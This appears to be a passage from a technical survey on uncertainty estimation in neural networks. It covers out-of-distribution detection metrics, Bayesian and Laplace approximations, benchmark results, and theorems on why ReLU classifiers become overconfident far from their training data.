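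The ReLU kernel's high score is also weak evidence that its uncertainty tracks the data. When D'Angelo and Henning searched two-dimensional slices of the input space for the images with the lowest uncertainty, they found pictures that barely resembled digits. Some of the kernel's success on clothing may be due to brightness, because the prior variance of a ReLU network grows with the length of the input vector, and pictures of clothing tend to have more bright pixels than handwritten digits. A detector that relies on brightness might do badly on dark OOD images.

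Exact or nearly exact inference can still improve on ordinary training. In *Exploring the Uncertainty Properties of Neural Networks' Implicit Priors*, Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2020) built classifiers from infinite-width kernels and sampled their posteriors after training on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They then tested the models on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of those classes. An ordinary convolutional network had a mean confidence of 72 per cent, compared with 46 per cent for the infinite-width Bayesian version of the same architecture. On CIFAR-100, which contains other kinds of object, the ordinary network's mean confidence was 81 per cent and the Bayesian model's was 47 per cent. The Bayesian model was also slightly more accurate on familiar images, at 61 per cent compared with 58 per cent.

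Adlam and colleagues conclude that conventional training, which settles on one set of weights, is partly responsible for the poor calibration of ordinary networks. Their result is consistent with that of D'Angelo and Henning, because a model can become less overconfident without reverting to the prior. The prior in this experiment treats all ten classes alike, so a fully reverted prediction would have a confidence of 10 per cent. The model's confidence was 46 per cent, which shows that its predictions for pictures of house numbers still depended on its training on CIFAR-10.

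### Priors that hold only where someone has imposed them

If common architectures imply unsuitable priors, a modeller could choose a GP with better properties and make the network imitate it. One method, the ridgelet prior, sets the distribution of the weights so that the network's functions approximate draws from the chosen GP. D'Angelo and Henning tried it on a network with 3,000 hidden units. The method works within a region the modeller selects in advance, but the network's functions need not resemble the GP outside that region.

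*FSP-Laplace* (2024) applies a GP prior during training instead, by comparing the network's functions with the GP at a set of *context points*. The method could make a network produce periodic functions, or functions with a particular smoothness or length scale, without changing the architecture. It also gave useful uncertainty estimates, and its predictions returned to the prior mean. But the periodic behaviour, for example, held within the region the context points covered.

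The restriction is mild for a function of one variable, where a few hundred points can cover any plausible range. For photographs, no feasible set of points covers the space of possible inputs, so the modeller has to guess which unfamiliar images will turn up. D'Angelo and Henning compare this with training a network directly on examples of OOD data. In both cases the uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs comes from the modeller's choice of examples, and the prediction for an input unlike any of them depends on the architecture and its weights.

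## How uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs is measured

Adlam and colleagues compared models by their average confidence on photographs of house numbers, while D'Angelo and Henning compared kernels by AUROC. The same model can score well on one measure and poorly on the other, because average confidence depends on how large the model's uncertainty is, while AUROC depends only on how that uncertainty ranks the inputs.

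### Confidence, entropy and disagreement

The simplest protocol is to collect $m$ unfamiliar inputs and average the model's confidence on them. This gives the mean maximum confidence:

$$\text{MMC}=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\max_c\,p(y=c\mid x_i,\mathcal D).$$

With $C$ classes, the lowest possible mean confidence is $1/C$, which is 50 per cent for the cat-dog classifier and 10 per cent for a ten-class one, so results from different tasks are not directly comparable. The mean also doesn't show how confidence varies between inputs. A ten-class model that is 100 per cent confident on half the inputs and 10 per cent confident on the rest has the same mean as one that is 55 per cent confident on all of them. A rule that accepts any prediction with confidence above 80 per cent would accept half the first model's answers and none of the second's.

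Predictive entropy takes all the class probabilities into account. If the top class has a probability of 50 per cent, the entropy is 1 bit when one other class has the rest, and about 2.6 bits when nine other classes share the rest equally.

To measure disagreement, an experimenter draws $S$ networks from the approximate posterior and applies the earlier formula for mutual information to their predictions. The estimate cannot exceed $\log_2 S$ bits, so two networks give at most one bit even with a thousand classes. Gillis and Trappenberg describe alternatives that compare the sampled predictions in pairs. The version based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, is more sensitive but has no upper limit. Suppose one network gives "cat" a probability of one half and another gives it one in a million. The mutual information is 0.31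 bits and the pairwise score is 2.5 bits. If the second network's probability drops to one in a trillion, the mutual information barely changes but the pairwise score doubles, even though the networks disagree no more than before in practical terms.

None of these numbers measures reversion to the prior. To measure it, an experimenter would also have to draw networks from the prior and compare the prior and posterior distributions of $f(x_*)$ at the same input. The distance to the optimal constant solution, which researchers use to study ordinary networks, doesn't measure reversion to the prior either.

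### Ranking familiar and unfamiliar inputs

Detection benchmarks add a set of familiar test inputs and treat the uncertainty $s(x)$ as a score for telling the two sets apart. The AUROC, which *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet* (2023) calls a proper metric for this task, is the ranking probability from the previous section, with ties counted as half:

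$$\text{AUROC}=P\big(s(x_{\text{out}})>s(x_{\text{in}})\big)+\tfrac12P\big(s(x_{\text{out}})=s(x_{\text{in}})\big).$$

Suppose four familiar inputs have uncertainties of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and four unfamiliar ones have 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8. The unfamiliar input has the higher uncertainty in 14 of the 16 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.875.

A deployed detector needs a threshold, and the false positive rate at 95 per cent acceptance describes one common choice. The experimenter sets the threshold $\tau$ so that 95 per cent of familiar inputs fall below it, and then counts the unfamiliar inputs that also get through:

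$$\text{FPR95}=P\big(s(x_{\text{out}})\le\tau\big),\qquad P\big(s(x_{\text{in}})\le\tau\big)=0.95.$$

A false positive here is an unfamiliar input that the detector accepts as familiar. A score unrelated to familiarity has a false positive rate of 95 per cent, not 50.

An alarm is less useful when unfamiliar inputs are rare, and neither number reflects this. Suppose 100 inputs in 100,000 are unfamiliar and the false positive rate, the share of unfamiliar inputs accepted as familiar, is 60 per cent. The detector flags 40 unfamiliar inputs and 4,995 familiar ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is correct.

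### Detection without caution

A classifier with a confidence of 0.99 on every familiar input and 0.95 on every unfamiliar one would rank them without error, so its AUROC would be 1 and its false positive rate zero. But it would still label the aeroplane a cat or a dog with 95 per cent confidence, and the rule that accepts anything above 80 per cent would accept that label. The perfect AUROC shows only that a suitable threshold exists between 0.95 and 0.99. To benefit, a designer has to find that threshold and build a separate rule around it.

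A designer can also change how cautious a model is without changing how well it detects unfamiliar inputs. Dividing the two-class model's logits by 10 lowers its confidence from 0.99 to 0.61 on familiar inputs and from 0.95 to 0.57 on unfamiliar ones, but the AUROC is still 1. Mean confidence on unfamiliar inputs has improved greatly, but only because the model has become less confident on all inputs. Low mean confidence on unfamiliar inputs is therefore a good result only if the model remains suitably confident on familiar ones.

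### Tests that use the correct answers

Calibration means that confidence matches accuracy: of the predictions made with 80 per cent confidence, about 80 per cent should be right. To measure it, experimenters sort $n$ predictions into bins $B_1,\dots,B_K$ by confidence and compute the expected calibration error,

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{k=1}^K\frac{|B_k|}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}(B_k)-\text{confidence}(B_k)\big|.$$

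Binned calibration scores depend on the choice of bins, so Gillis and Trappenberg recommend using several metrics together. They also warn that good calibration on familiar data only weakly predicts behaviour when the data shifts. Graded corruption tests therefore repeat the measurement on increasingly corrupted images. A widely used suite applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, at five levels of severity.

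In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened CIFAR-10 test images in steps, and one network's accuracy fell from 93.7 per cent on the originals to 80.4, 55.2 and finally 37.9 per cent. If its mean confidence had stayed at 94 per cent, the network would have looked well calibrated on the originals but been overconfident by 56 percentage points on the brightest images.

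This protocol suits covariate shift, where correct labels exist. For classes the model has never seen, accuracy is zero by definition, so the calibration error equals the mean confidence. A cat-versus-dog classifier shown images of aeroplanes would have a calibration error of 50 percentage points even if it gave each class a probability of 50%, the least confident prediction it can make.

Another way to use the correct answers is to let the classifier abstain. It answers only when a confidence score $g(x)$ reaches a threshold $\tau$, and the experimenter records

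$$\text{coverage}(\tau)=P\big(g(x)\ge\tau\big),\qquad \text{risk}(\tau)=P\big(\hat y\ne y\mid g(x)\ge\tau\big).$$

Coverage is the share of inputs the classifier answers, and risk is its error rate on those. Averaging the risk over all levels of coverage gives the area under the risk-coverage curve, where lower is better. If only the second most confident of four predictions is wrong, the risk is 0, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 as coverage rises from one answer to four, an average of 0.27. If only the least confident is wrong, the average is 0.06. The area depends on accuracy as well as on how predictions are ranked by confidence, so a more accurate classifier can score better even if its confidence is no better at distinguishing errors from correct answers.

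### Tests without a chosen set of unfamiliar inputs

All the detection scores above depend on which unfamiliar images the experimenter picked. One alternative is to start from an input $x$, multiply it by a growing factor $\alpha$, and plot

$$c(\alpha)=\max_c\,p(y=c\mid\alpha x,\mathcal D),\qquad \alpha=1,\,10,\,100,\dots$$

For a linear classifier without a bias and with a logit of 1 at $x$, the confidence is 73 per cent at $\alpha=1$ and 99.995 per cent at $\alpha=10$. A model that becomes cautious far from its data should instead become less confident as $\alpha$ grows. The limit of $c(\alpha)$ is often easier to derive than the model's behaviour on photographs. But the test covers only straight rays from the origin, and large values of $\alpha$ produce images far brighter than any camera can record. Low confidence far along these rays is therefore little evidence that the model will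 be uncertain about an aeroplane at normal brightness.

D'Angelo and Henning propose working in the opposite direction. They suggest sampling from the regions where the model is *certain* and checking whether the samples resemble the training data. The procedure treats the posterior standard deviation $\sigma(x)$ as an energy and draws inputs from

$$\tilde p(x)\propto\exp\big(-\sigma(x)/T\big),$$

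where the temperature $T$ controls how strongly the sampling favours low uncertainty. One can compare the samples with the training data by eye or with a statistical measure of discrepancy. The infinitely wide ReLU network from the previous section detected pictures of clothing almost perfectly but would fail this test.

In a small demonstration, D'Angelo and Henning fitted a cosine-network GP to the left half of a one-dimensional dataset, then sampled inputs where its uncertainty was low and labelled them with its predictions. A model trained on these samples and the right half of the data closely resembled one trained on all the real data. The samples could replace the left half because the GP's uncertainty was low only near its training points.

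The temperature $T$ has to be chosen carefully. Suppose the uncertainty is ideal: 0 in the training region, which fills 1 per cent of the search space, and 1 everywhere else. With $T=1$, fewer than 3 per cent of the samples come from the training region, because the rest of the space is so much larger. With $T=0.1$, more than 99 per cent do. In an image space with hundreds of dimensions, the imbalance in volume is far greater, and it becomes difficult to find the low-uncertainty regions at all.

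### Uncertainty about the label

Li and colleagues object to any use of a classifier's uncertainty to detect unfamiliar inputs, because that uncertainty is about which label applies, not whether the input came from a different distribution. For example, a classifier trained on cats and dogs may be uncertain how to label a familiar kind of photograph, such as one of a cat beside a dog, yet have no doubt about which label to give an aeroplane. The objection also applies to measuring disagreement between posterior samples, since that disagreement is still only about labels.

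Li and colleagues tested both kinds of mismatch on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Many of its images show several objects, and human annotators had recorded which ones had more than one valid label. The researchers compared these multi-label images with ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from other classes. The AUROC was only about 0.6, which means the uncertainty scores ranked an image from an unfamiliar class above an ambiguous image from a familiar class about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

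Fourteen models were tested for confident mistakes on foreign images from ImageNet-OOD, textures and wildlife photographs. With maximum confidence as the score and a threshold that accepted 95 per cent of familiar images, the models also accepted 66.5 per cent of the foreign images on average. The average was also above 60 per cent for entropy and two scores based on the logits. These results are better than chance, which would give 95 per cent. On pictures of striped textures, every score tested was close to chance.

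Li and colleagues found similar failures in language. They took a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, and tested it on sentence pairs from two other datasets. On SNLI, which consists of image captions, the false positive rates were 95 to 96 per cent, no better than chance. On QNLI, which comes from questions about Wikipedia articles, they report rates above 92 per cent in the text but 83 to 88 per cent in the table.

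Detectors based on a network's features do not reliably identify unfamiliar inputs. Features are the internal numbers from which the last layer computes its logits, and these detectors measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training classes. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The network had not needed to tell dogs from cats during training, and the features of the two overlapped almost entirely. The feature distance had an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance level.

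On ImageNet they also trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and foreign images, which a real detector could not do because it has no foreign images in advance. Even this classifier could not fully separate the harder sets. Some of the needed information was missing from the features, and no rule applied to them afterwards can recover it. The information that was present lay in only a few directions. Measuring distance only along the most useful directions improved the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, but finding them required examples of the foreign images, and directions chosen for one foreign dataset worked worse on others.

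These results rule out a general guarantee, but a classifier's uncertainty may still be useful in practice, depending on what a user needs it for.

### Flagging likely errors instead

A safeguard meant to stop wrong answers should flag an ambiguous familiar image and leave alone an unusual image that the model classifies correctly, so it may not need to recognise unfamiliar inputs at all. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) therefore argue that a score should be judged by whether it predicts the classifier's own failures, and they propose the area under the risk-coverage curve as the main metric. Guérin and colleagues apply the same argument to runtime monitors, which reject unsafe predictions while a system is operating.

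The brightness example shows how much detecting OOD images can differ from catching errors. On an equal mix of original images and images at the first level of brightening, a perfect OOD detector would reject every brightened image. It would discard about four correct answers for every error it stopped, and it would miss the quarter of all errors that occur on original images. In wider tests with 27 OOD datasets, two network architectures and six monitors, Guérin and colleagues found that very good OOD scores could give a false impression of safety and did not identify the best monitor for catching errors.

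Experiments also suggest that a single network's ordinary confidence, its maximum softmax probability, detects errors well. Jaeger and colleagues compared scores from several research fields on corrupted inputs, new varieties of known classes, and entirely new classes, and found that maximum softmax probability performed best overall. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) likewise found that no advanced score consistently beat it across medical datasets.

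This reply answers much of Li and colleagues' evidence. A low AUROC on multi-label images matters little if the model is often wrong about those images. The SNLI result is also less alarming than it looks, because SNLI has the same three labels as the training data and a confident answer may well be correct. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a related problem in classifiers trained on partly wrong labels. Their scores for mistakes on familiar images overlapped with their scores for OOD images, and 93.2 per cent of these mistakes had below-median confidence. This problem largely disappears too, because a safeguard that rejects both groups does not need to tell them apart, though an engineer deciding whether to add new classes would.

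The reply does not help with unseen classes. A model misclassifies every input from such a class, as *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet* points out, so every one that passes the safeguard is an error. On ImageNet-OOD, between 56 and 83 per cent of images passed at the usual threshold, depending on the model. Flagging likely errors is therefore a reasonable aim where most shifts preserve the label, but a safeguard still has to recognise new kinds of object where they are common, and the model's confidence often does not reveal them.

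### Scores in 2026

The benchmark by Hofman and colleagues tests 23 methods on both tasks, which makes it possible to check whether success at one carries over to the other. For error detection they reject the most uncertain predictions step by step and report the average accuracy on the rest. For OOD detection they report the AUROC of each method's epistemic score. The results below are for ImageNet, and higher is better throughout:

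| Method | Average accuracy with rejection | AUROC, near OOD | AUROC, far OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.927 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| Single network, rescaled logits | 0.914 | 0.788 | 0.803 |
| BNN | 0.930 | 0.748 | 0.778 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.916 | 0.785 | 0.821 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.935 | 0.783 | 0.820 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.930 | 0.800 | 0.828 |
| Credal relative likelihood | 0.927 | 0.806 | 0.827 |

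The BNN in this benchmark approximates the posterior with a separate Gaussian for each weight. The Laplace approximation centres a Gaussian on the trained weights, and the deep ensemble averages ten separately trained networks. The two credal methods replace a single prediction with a range of probabilities for each class.

The best result for near OOD images is 0.806, which means the method ranks about one pair in five incorrectly. Gains in error detection are also small, with the deep ensemble lowering the average error rate from 7.3 to 6.5 per cent. Different methods also do better on the two tasks. With rejection, the BNN does slightly better than a single network, but it does worse on near OOD images. The Laplace approximation shows the reverse pattern. A user who chose a method by its OOD score could therefore get a worse error detector than a single network.

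How the networks' predictions are summarised can matter as much as the networks themselves. The credal wrapper uses the same ten trained networks as the deep ensemble. It takes the lowest and highest probability that any of them gives each class, and scores an input by the gap between the highest and lowest entropy these ranges allow. On CIFAR-10, this change alone raises the far OOD score from 0.928 to 0.952. Sharing all but the last layer among an ensemble's ten members has a much larger effect, lowering the score to about 0.50, or chance level, on both near and far OOD images for CIFAR-10. This ensemble's average accuracy with rejection is still 0.994, so its performance on familiar images does not reveal the problem.

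The BNN scores below the single network on CIFAR-10 in all three columns, with 0.835 against 0.912 on far OOD images. This gap alone does not measure the quality of Bayesian inference. D'Angelo and Henning point out that we cannot judge an approximation by its OOD scores unless we know how the exact posterior would perform on the same problem. If the exact posterior is a poor detector, a more faithful approximation could score worse.

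## The confidence of ReLU classifiers far from the data

Multiplying an input by an ever larger factor $\alpha$ tests whether a classifier becomes less confident far from its training data. For ReLU networks, the outcome can be derived mathematically, without experiments. As $\alpha$ grows, an ordinary network's confidence approaches 100 per cent in almost every direction. If the weights have a Gaussian distribution instead of fixed values, the confidence levels off below 100 per cent, anywhere from an even split between the classes to near certainty.

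### Every ray ends in a straight line

A ReLU unit either passes its input on unchanged or outputs zero. As long as the same units stay active, each layer only multiplies by a matrix and adds a constant vector, so the whole network reduces to one affine function, $f(x)=Vx+a$. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, write the matrix as

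$$V=W^{(L+1)}D^{(L)}W^{(L)}\cdots D^{(1)}W^{(1)},$$

where $W^{(l)}$ holds the weights of layer $l$, and $D^{(l)}$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for each inactive one. Different inputs activate different units, so the network is *piecewise affine*. The input space divides into finitely many convex regions with flat sides, each with its own $V$ and $a$. For example, $f(x)=2\max(0,x-1)-\max(0,x-3)$ has a slope of 0 up to $x=1$, a slope of 2 from there to $x=3$, and a slope of 1 from then on. Convolutions, residual connections and pooling preserve this property.

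A ray $\alpha x$ going outwards from the origin cannot return to a region it has left, because a convex region that contains two points of the ray also contains everything between them. There are only finitely many regions, so the ray eventually enters one that it never leaves. Beyond that point, $f(\alpha x)=\alpha Vx+a$ with $V$ and $a$ fixed, so the output changes linearly with $\alpha$.

### A single network becomes certain

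The softmax function turns the logits $f_k$ into class probabilities $e^{f_k}/\sum_r e^{f_r}$. Let $v_k$ be the row of $V$ that belongs to class $k$, and let $k^*$ be the class with the largest $v_k^\top x$. In the last region, the probability of that class is

$$\frac{1}{1+\sum_{k\neq k^*}\exp\!\big(-\alpha\,(v_{k^*}-v_k)^\top x+a_k-a_{k^*}\big)}.$$

Every exponent falls towards minus infinity as $\alpha$ grows, so the confidence tends to 1.

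The theorem holds for almost every $x$. The exceptions are directions in which two classes tie exactly, and they have zero volume as long as no region's $V$ contains two identical rows. Hein and colleagues find it hardly imaginable that a normally trained network would break this condition everywhere it matters. The condition fails, for example, when every unit in the last hidden layer is inactive, which leaves the logits constant. With random weights and a single hidden layer of 20 units, this happens in about one direction in a million.

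Adjusting the outputs after training does not remove the problem. If a designer divides all the logits by 10, the network still reaches the same confidence, at roughly ten times the distance from the data.

The theorem depends on the architecture, since some networks with fixed weights do become uncertain far from the data. Hein and colleagues prove this for radial basis networks, whose logits are sums of Gaussian bumps centred on the training points. Far from all of these points, the bumps and therefore the logits are close to zero, so the classes are nearly equally likely. For example, suppose there are ten classes, the bumps have the form $e^{-\lVert x-x_l\rVert^2}$, and the coefficients of any two classes differ by at most 10 in total. Every class then has a probability between 9 and 11 per cent when the input is at least 2.2 units from every training point.

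Hein and colleagues tested how far from the data ordinary networks become overconfident by scaling up the pixel values of random noise images until the networks reached 99.9 per cent confidence. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for house numbers (SVHN). They also trained networks to have low confidence on noise, which raised the factor to 45 for CIFAR-10 and to $3\times10^{15}$ for MNIST, but left it at 9.9 for CIFAR-100. Scaling still eventually led to high confidence, consistent with the theorem.

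### Averaging over Gaussian weights

Kristiadi and colleagues asked what changes if the weights have a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. They treat a classifier with two classes and a single logit. Near $\mu$, the logit is approximately a linear function of the weights, so it too has a Gaussian distribution. Its mean and variance are

$$m(x)=f(x;\mu),\qquad v(x)=g(x)^\top\Sigma\,g(x),$$

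where $g(x)$ is the gradient of the logit with respect to the weights. MacKay's approximation then gives the averaged probability as

$$p(y=1\mid x,\mathcal D)\approx\sigma\!\left(\frac{m(x)}{\sqrt{1+\pi v(x)/8}}\right),$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function.

In the last region along a ray, the mean logit is a straight line in $\alpha$. Its gradient with respect to the weights is also a fixed vector times $\alpha$ plus a constant. The variance contains the gradient twice, so it grows as $\alpha^2$, and the standard deviation grows as $\alpha$. Write $u$ for the size of the mean logit's growth per unit of $\alpha$, and $s$ for the growth of the standard deviation. Ignoring the constants, the confidence is

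$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{\alpha u}{\sqrt{1+\pi\alpha^2s^2/8}}\right)\;\longrightarrow\;\sigma\!\left(\frac{u}{s\sqrt{\pi/8}}\right).$$

The factor $\alpha$ cancels, so the limit depends only on the ratio of the two growth rates. If $u=s=1$, the limit is $\sigma(1.60)$, or about 0.83. If the standard deviation grows three times as fast as the mean, it is $\sigma(0.53)$, or about 0.63. With $u=1$, the confidence at different scales is:

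| Scale $\alpha$ | Fixed weights | $s=1$ | $s=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 70.0% | 61.5% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 82.9% | 63.0% |
| 100 | 100.0% | 83.1% | 63.0% |

The limit can also be explained without MacKay's approximation or a Gaussian. Every weight setting drawn from the distribution gives a ReLU network whose probability for one class approaches 1 as $\alpha$ grows. The average prediction for each class therefore approaches the share of sampled networks that predict it. For a Gaussian logit, 84 per cent of the networks predict the majority class when $u=s$, and 63 per cent do when $s=3u$. The remaining uncertainty comes entirely from disagreement between the networks, so the expected entropy falls to zero and, when $u=s$, the mutual information rises to 0.63 bits.

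### What the two theorems guarantee

Kristiadi and colleagues turn this calculation into an upper limit that holds for all inputs $x$. For a Gaussian over the weights of all layers, with at least as many weights as input variables,

$$\lim_{\alpha\to\infty}\text{confidence}(\alpha x)\;\le\;\sigma\!\left(\frac{\lVert\mathbf u\rVert}{s_{\min}(J)\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{8}\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)}}\right).$$

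Here $\mathbf u$ is the vector of slopes in the last region, and $J$ contains the derivatives of these slopes with respect to the weights. Its smallest singular value, $s_{\min}(J)$, measures how weakly the slopes can respond to a change in the weights. The smallest eigenvalue of the covariance, $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)$, is the distribution's smallest variance in any direction.

The second theorem fixes every layer except the last and puts a Gaussian only on the last layer's weights. The earlier layers then supply a fixed list of features, and the limit on the confidence becomes

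$$\lim_{\alpha\to\infty}\text{confidence}(\alpha x)\;\le\;\sigma\!\left(\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{8}\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)}}\right),$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ now refer to the last layer alone. To prove it, Kristiadi and colleagues bound the mean logit from above by $\lVert\mu\rVert$ times the length of the feature vector, and its standard deviation from below by $\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)}$ times the same length. The length cancels.

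Both bounds can be very loose. If $\lVert\mu\rVert=1$ and the smallest eigenvalue is 0.01, the second theorem guarantees only that the confidence stays below about 99.99999 per cent. Training data tend to determine at least some combinations of weights precisely, so the smallest eigenvalue is likely to be tiny. The theorems show that certainty far from the data is not inevitable, but a user who wants low confidence there still has to check the actual limit.

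For networks without biases, the limit in the theorems is also an upper bound on the confidence at distant points on the ray. This offers little reassurance, because the bound holds only because the confidence rises towards the limit, as in the table above. In such a network $f(\alpha x)=\alpha f(x)$, so the rise starts at the origin. If the network labels a photograph with 95 per cent confidence, it will be at least 95 per cent confident about every brighter version. The confidence can be high near the data and lower further along the same ray only if the network has biases, which let the slope of $f$ change along the ray.

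Neither theorem requires the Gaussian to be a Bayesian posterior. Kristiadi and colleagues tried a last-layer Gaussian with the same variance in every direction, unrelated to the curvature of the training loss. Confidence far from the training data still stayed below 100 per cent, but the uncertainty near the data lacked structure. Moderate confidence far from the data is therefore no evidence of good Bayesian inference.

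### The last-layer Laplace approximation

The cheapest method Kristiadi and colleagues tested starts from a network that someone has already trained. It keeps the trained weights as the mean and takes the covariance of the last layer from

$$\Sigma=\Big(H+\frac{1}{\sigma_0^2}I\Big)^{-1},$$

where $\sigma_0^2$ is the prior variance and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the last layer's weights. A direction in which the loss curves sharply gets a small variance, because the data rule out weights far from the trained value. With two classes, the covariance has one row for each feature, or 2,048 for the large image network ResNet-152. The averaged prediction never crosses 50 per cent unless the original one does, so accuracy is unchanged.

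The formula also shows when this model reverts to its prior. In a direction with curvature $h$, the posterior variance is a fraction $1/(1+\sigma_0^2h)$ of the prior variance. With $\sigma_0^2=1$ and $h=99$ this fraction is 1 per cent, and it stays the same however far out an input lies in that direction. If no training image has a component in some direction of feature space, then $h=0$, weight decay has pulled the mean weight to zero, and the posterior in that direction equals the prior. The model therefore reverts to its prior on an unfamiliar image only if the image activates a combination of features that the training images left unused.

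Increasing $\sigma_0^2$ lowers confidence far from the data, but it also lowers it on familiar inputs, so the choice of value is a compromise. Tuning it on familiar validation data alone would ignore distant inputs. Kristiadi and colleagues chose the value that gave good predictions on validation images and high entropy on images of uniform noise. Their main test then used uniform noise multiplied by 100 or 2,000. This test was easy because they had already tuned $\sigma_0^2$ on a less bright version of the same noise.

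### Results on scaled noise

The following table gives the mean confidence on noise images whose pixel values were multiplied by 2,000. Besides the last-layer method, it includes two Laplace approximations for the weights of all layers. The diagonal version ignores correlations between weights, and the Kronecker version approximates those within each layer.

| Training set | Single network | Last layer | All layers, diagonal | All layers, Kronecker |
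|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100.0% | 99.9% | 84.9% | 55.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.7% | 17.4% | 60.7% | 61.8% |
| SVHN | 98.7% | 27.5% | 60.8% | 62.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.5% | 5.9% | 41.5% | 37.1% |

For CIFAR-10, the last-layer method lowered the confidence from 98.7 to 17.4 per cent, whereas rescaling the logits of the single network lowered it only to 98.4 per cent. An even split over ten classes would be 10 per cent, but the experiment was unlikely to reach that figure because it averaged 100 sampled predictions. If each were certain of a random class, the most frequent class would still receive about 15 per cent. The last-layer method was also fast, taking 1.7 seconds to predict the whole CIFAR-10 test set, compared with 1.2 seconds for the single network, 100 seconds for the diagonal all-layer method and 151 seconds for the Kronecker version.

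The last-layer method failed on MNIST, where its confidence far from the data was 99.9 per cent. Nearly all the sampled networks must have favoured the same class on each image. Kristiadi and colleagues suggest that, because of the architecture and the training procedure, the eigenvalues of the posterior covariance may have been too small to offset the large mean logits. This failure does not contradict their theorems, which cover only two classes and, even in that case, would hold if the confidence had a limit of 99.9 per cent.

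The all-layer methods had much lower confidence than the last-layer method on MNIST and much higher confidence on the other three datasets. Making more of the network Bayesian did not reliably bring its predictions closer to an even split between the classes. The confidence depends on how large the estimated covariance is relative to the mean logits, which differs from network to network.

The last-layer method also lowered confidence on familiar inputs. In a two-class version of CIFAR-10, made from two classes that are hard to tell apart, it reduced mean confidence from 98.9 to 50.6 per cent on scaled noise and from 96.3 to 76.4 per cent on familiar test images. A rule that accepts only predictions with confidence above 80 per cent would therefore reject many ordinary photographs.

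The gains were much smaller on real photographs. The ten-class CIFAR-10 network's mean confidence on images of house numbers fell from 62.5 to 45.9 per cent, but the AUROC, which measures how well the model tells these images from familiar ones, rose only from 0.958 to 0.964.

### Adding bends without end

The confidence of a Gaussian ReLU network levels off because the mean and the standard deviation of the logit grow at the same rate. To reach an even split, the standard deviation has to grow faster. The same three researchers achieve this in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, which adds a random function to the trained network:

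$$\tilde f(x)=f(x;w)+\hat f(x),\qquad \hat f\sim\mathcal{GP}(0,k).$$

The kernel $k$ comes from the infinite series of ReLU features. As the input moves outwards along any coordinate, $\hat f$ keeps bending, and each bend changes its slope by a random amount. The variance grows as $\alpha^3$ and the standard deviation as $\alpha^{1.5}$, so the ratio of mean to standard deviation shrinks as $1/\sqrt\alpha$. With a mean of $\alpha$ and a variance of $\alpha^3$, the confidence is 62 per cent at $\alpha=10$, 54 per cent at $\alpha=100$ and 50.4 per cent at $\alpha=10{,}000$. With $C$ classes, each logit gets its own random function, and every class probability provably tends to $1/C$ in every direction.

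The method needs no retraining. The variance of $\hat f$ is almost zero near the origin, and one can centre and rescale the training data to lie there. The labels then provide almost no information about $\hat f$, so the method leaves it at its prior and adds its variance when making a prediction. Far from the data, this prior supplies nearly all the variance. The mean logit becomes negligible next to the standard deviation, though it does not return to zero. The designer has in effect chosen how the added uncertainty grows with distance from the origin, and it would grow the same way for any training set in the same region.

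On noise multiplied by 2,000, the extension lowered the confidence of an all-layer Kronecker model from 64.5 to 29.9 per cent for CIFAR-10 and from 63.4 to 27.5 per cent for SVHN. These results agree with the theorem, even though it predicts 10 per cent, because the researchers averaged only ten sampled predictions. If ten samples were each certain of a random class out of ten, the most frequent class would receive 27.5 per cent on average, which is exactly the SVHN result.

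The first version of the method changes little near the training data, where the added variance is still small. The researchers therefore also placed bends in the feature spaces of the hidden layers and combined the result with the last-layer method. For the MNIST network, the share of uniform noise images mistaken for familiar ones fell from 99.7 per cent to zero, and the share of clothing images fell from 19.1 to 1.3 per cent. For handwritten letters, which resemble digits, the share fell only from 23.3 to 21.9 per cent. For the CIFAR-10 network tested on CIFAR-100, it stayed at 58.2 per cent. Tuning the added variance on synthetic noise images lowered the CIFAR-100 share to 54.7 per cent but raised the calibration error on familiar images from 2.8 to 12.5 per cent.

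### When every uncertainty score levels off

Ulmer and Cinà (2021), in *Know Your Limits*, draw a more pessimistic conclusion from the same geometry. They increase only one input variable, as when one laboratory value in a patient's record is extreme. They prove that if this variable affects every logit in the last region, the maximum probability, the predictive entropy, the variance between sampled predictions and the mutual information all approach fixed values. The result applies to ensembles and to sampling methods such as Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random units at prediction time. They argue that such models cannot reliably detect OOD inputs because uncertainty does not keep growing as the input moves away from the data.

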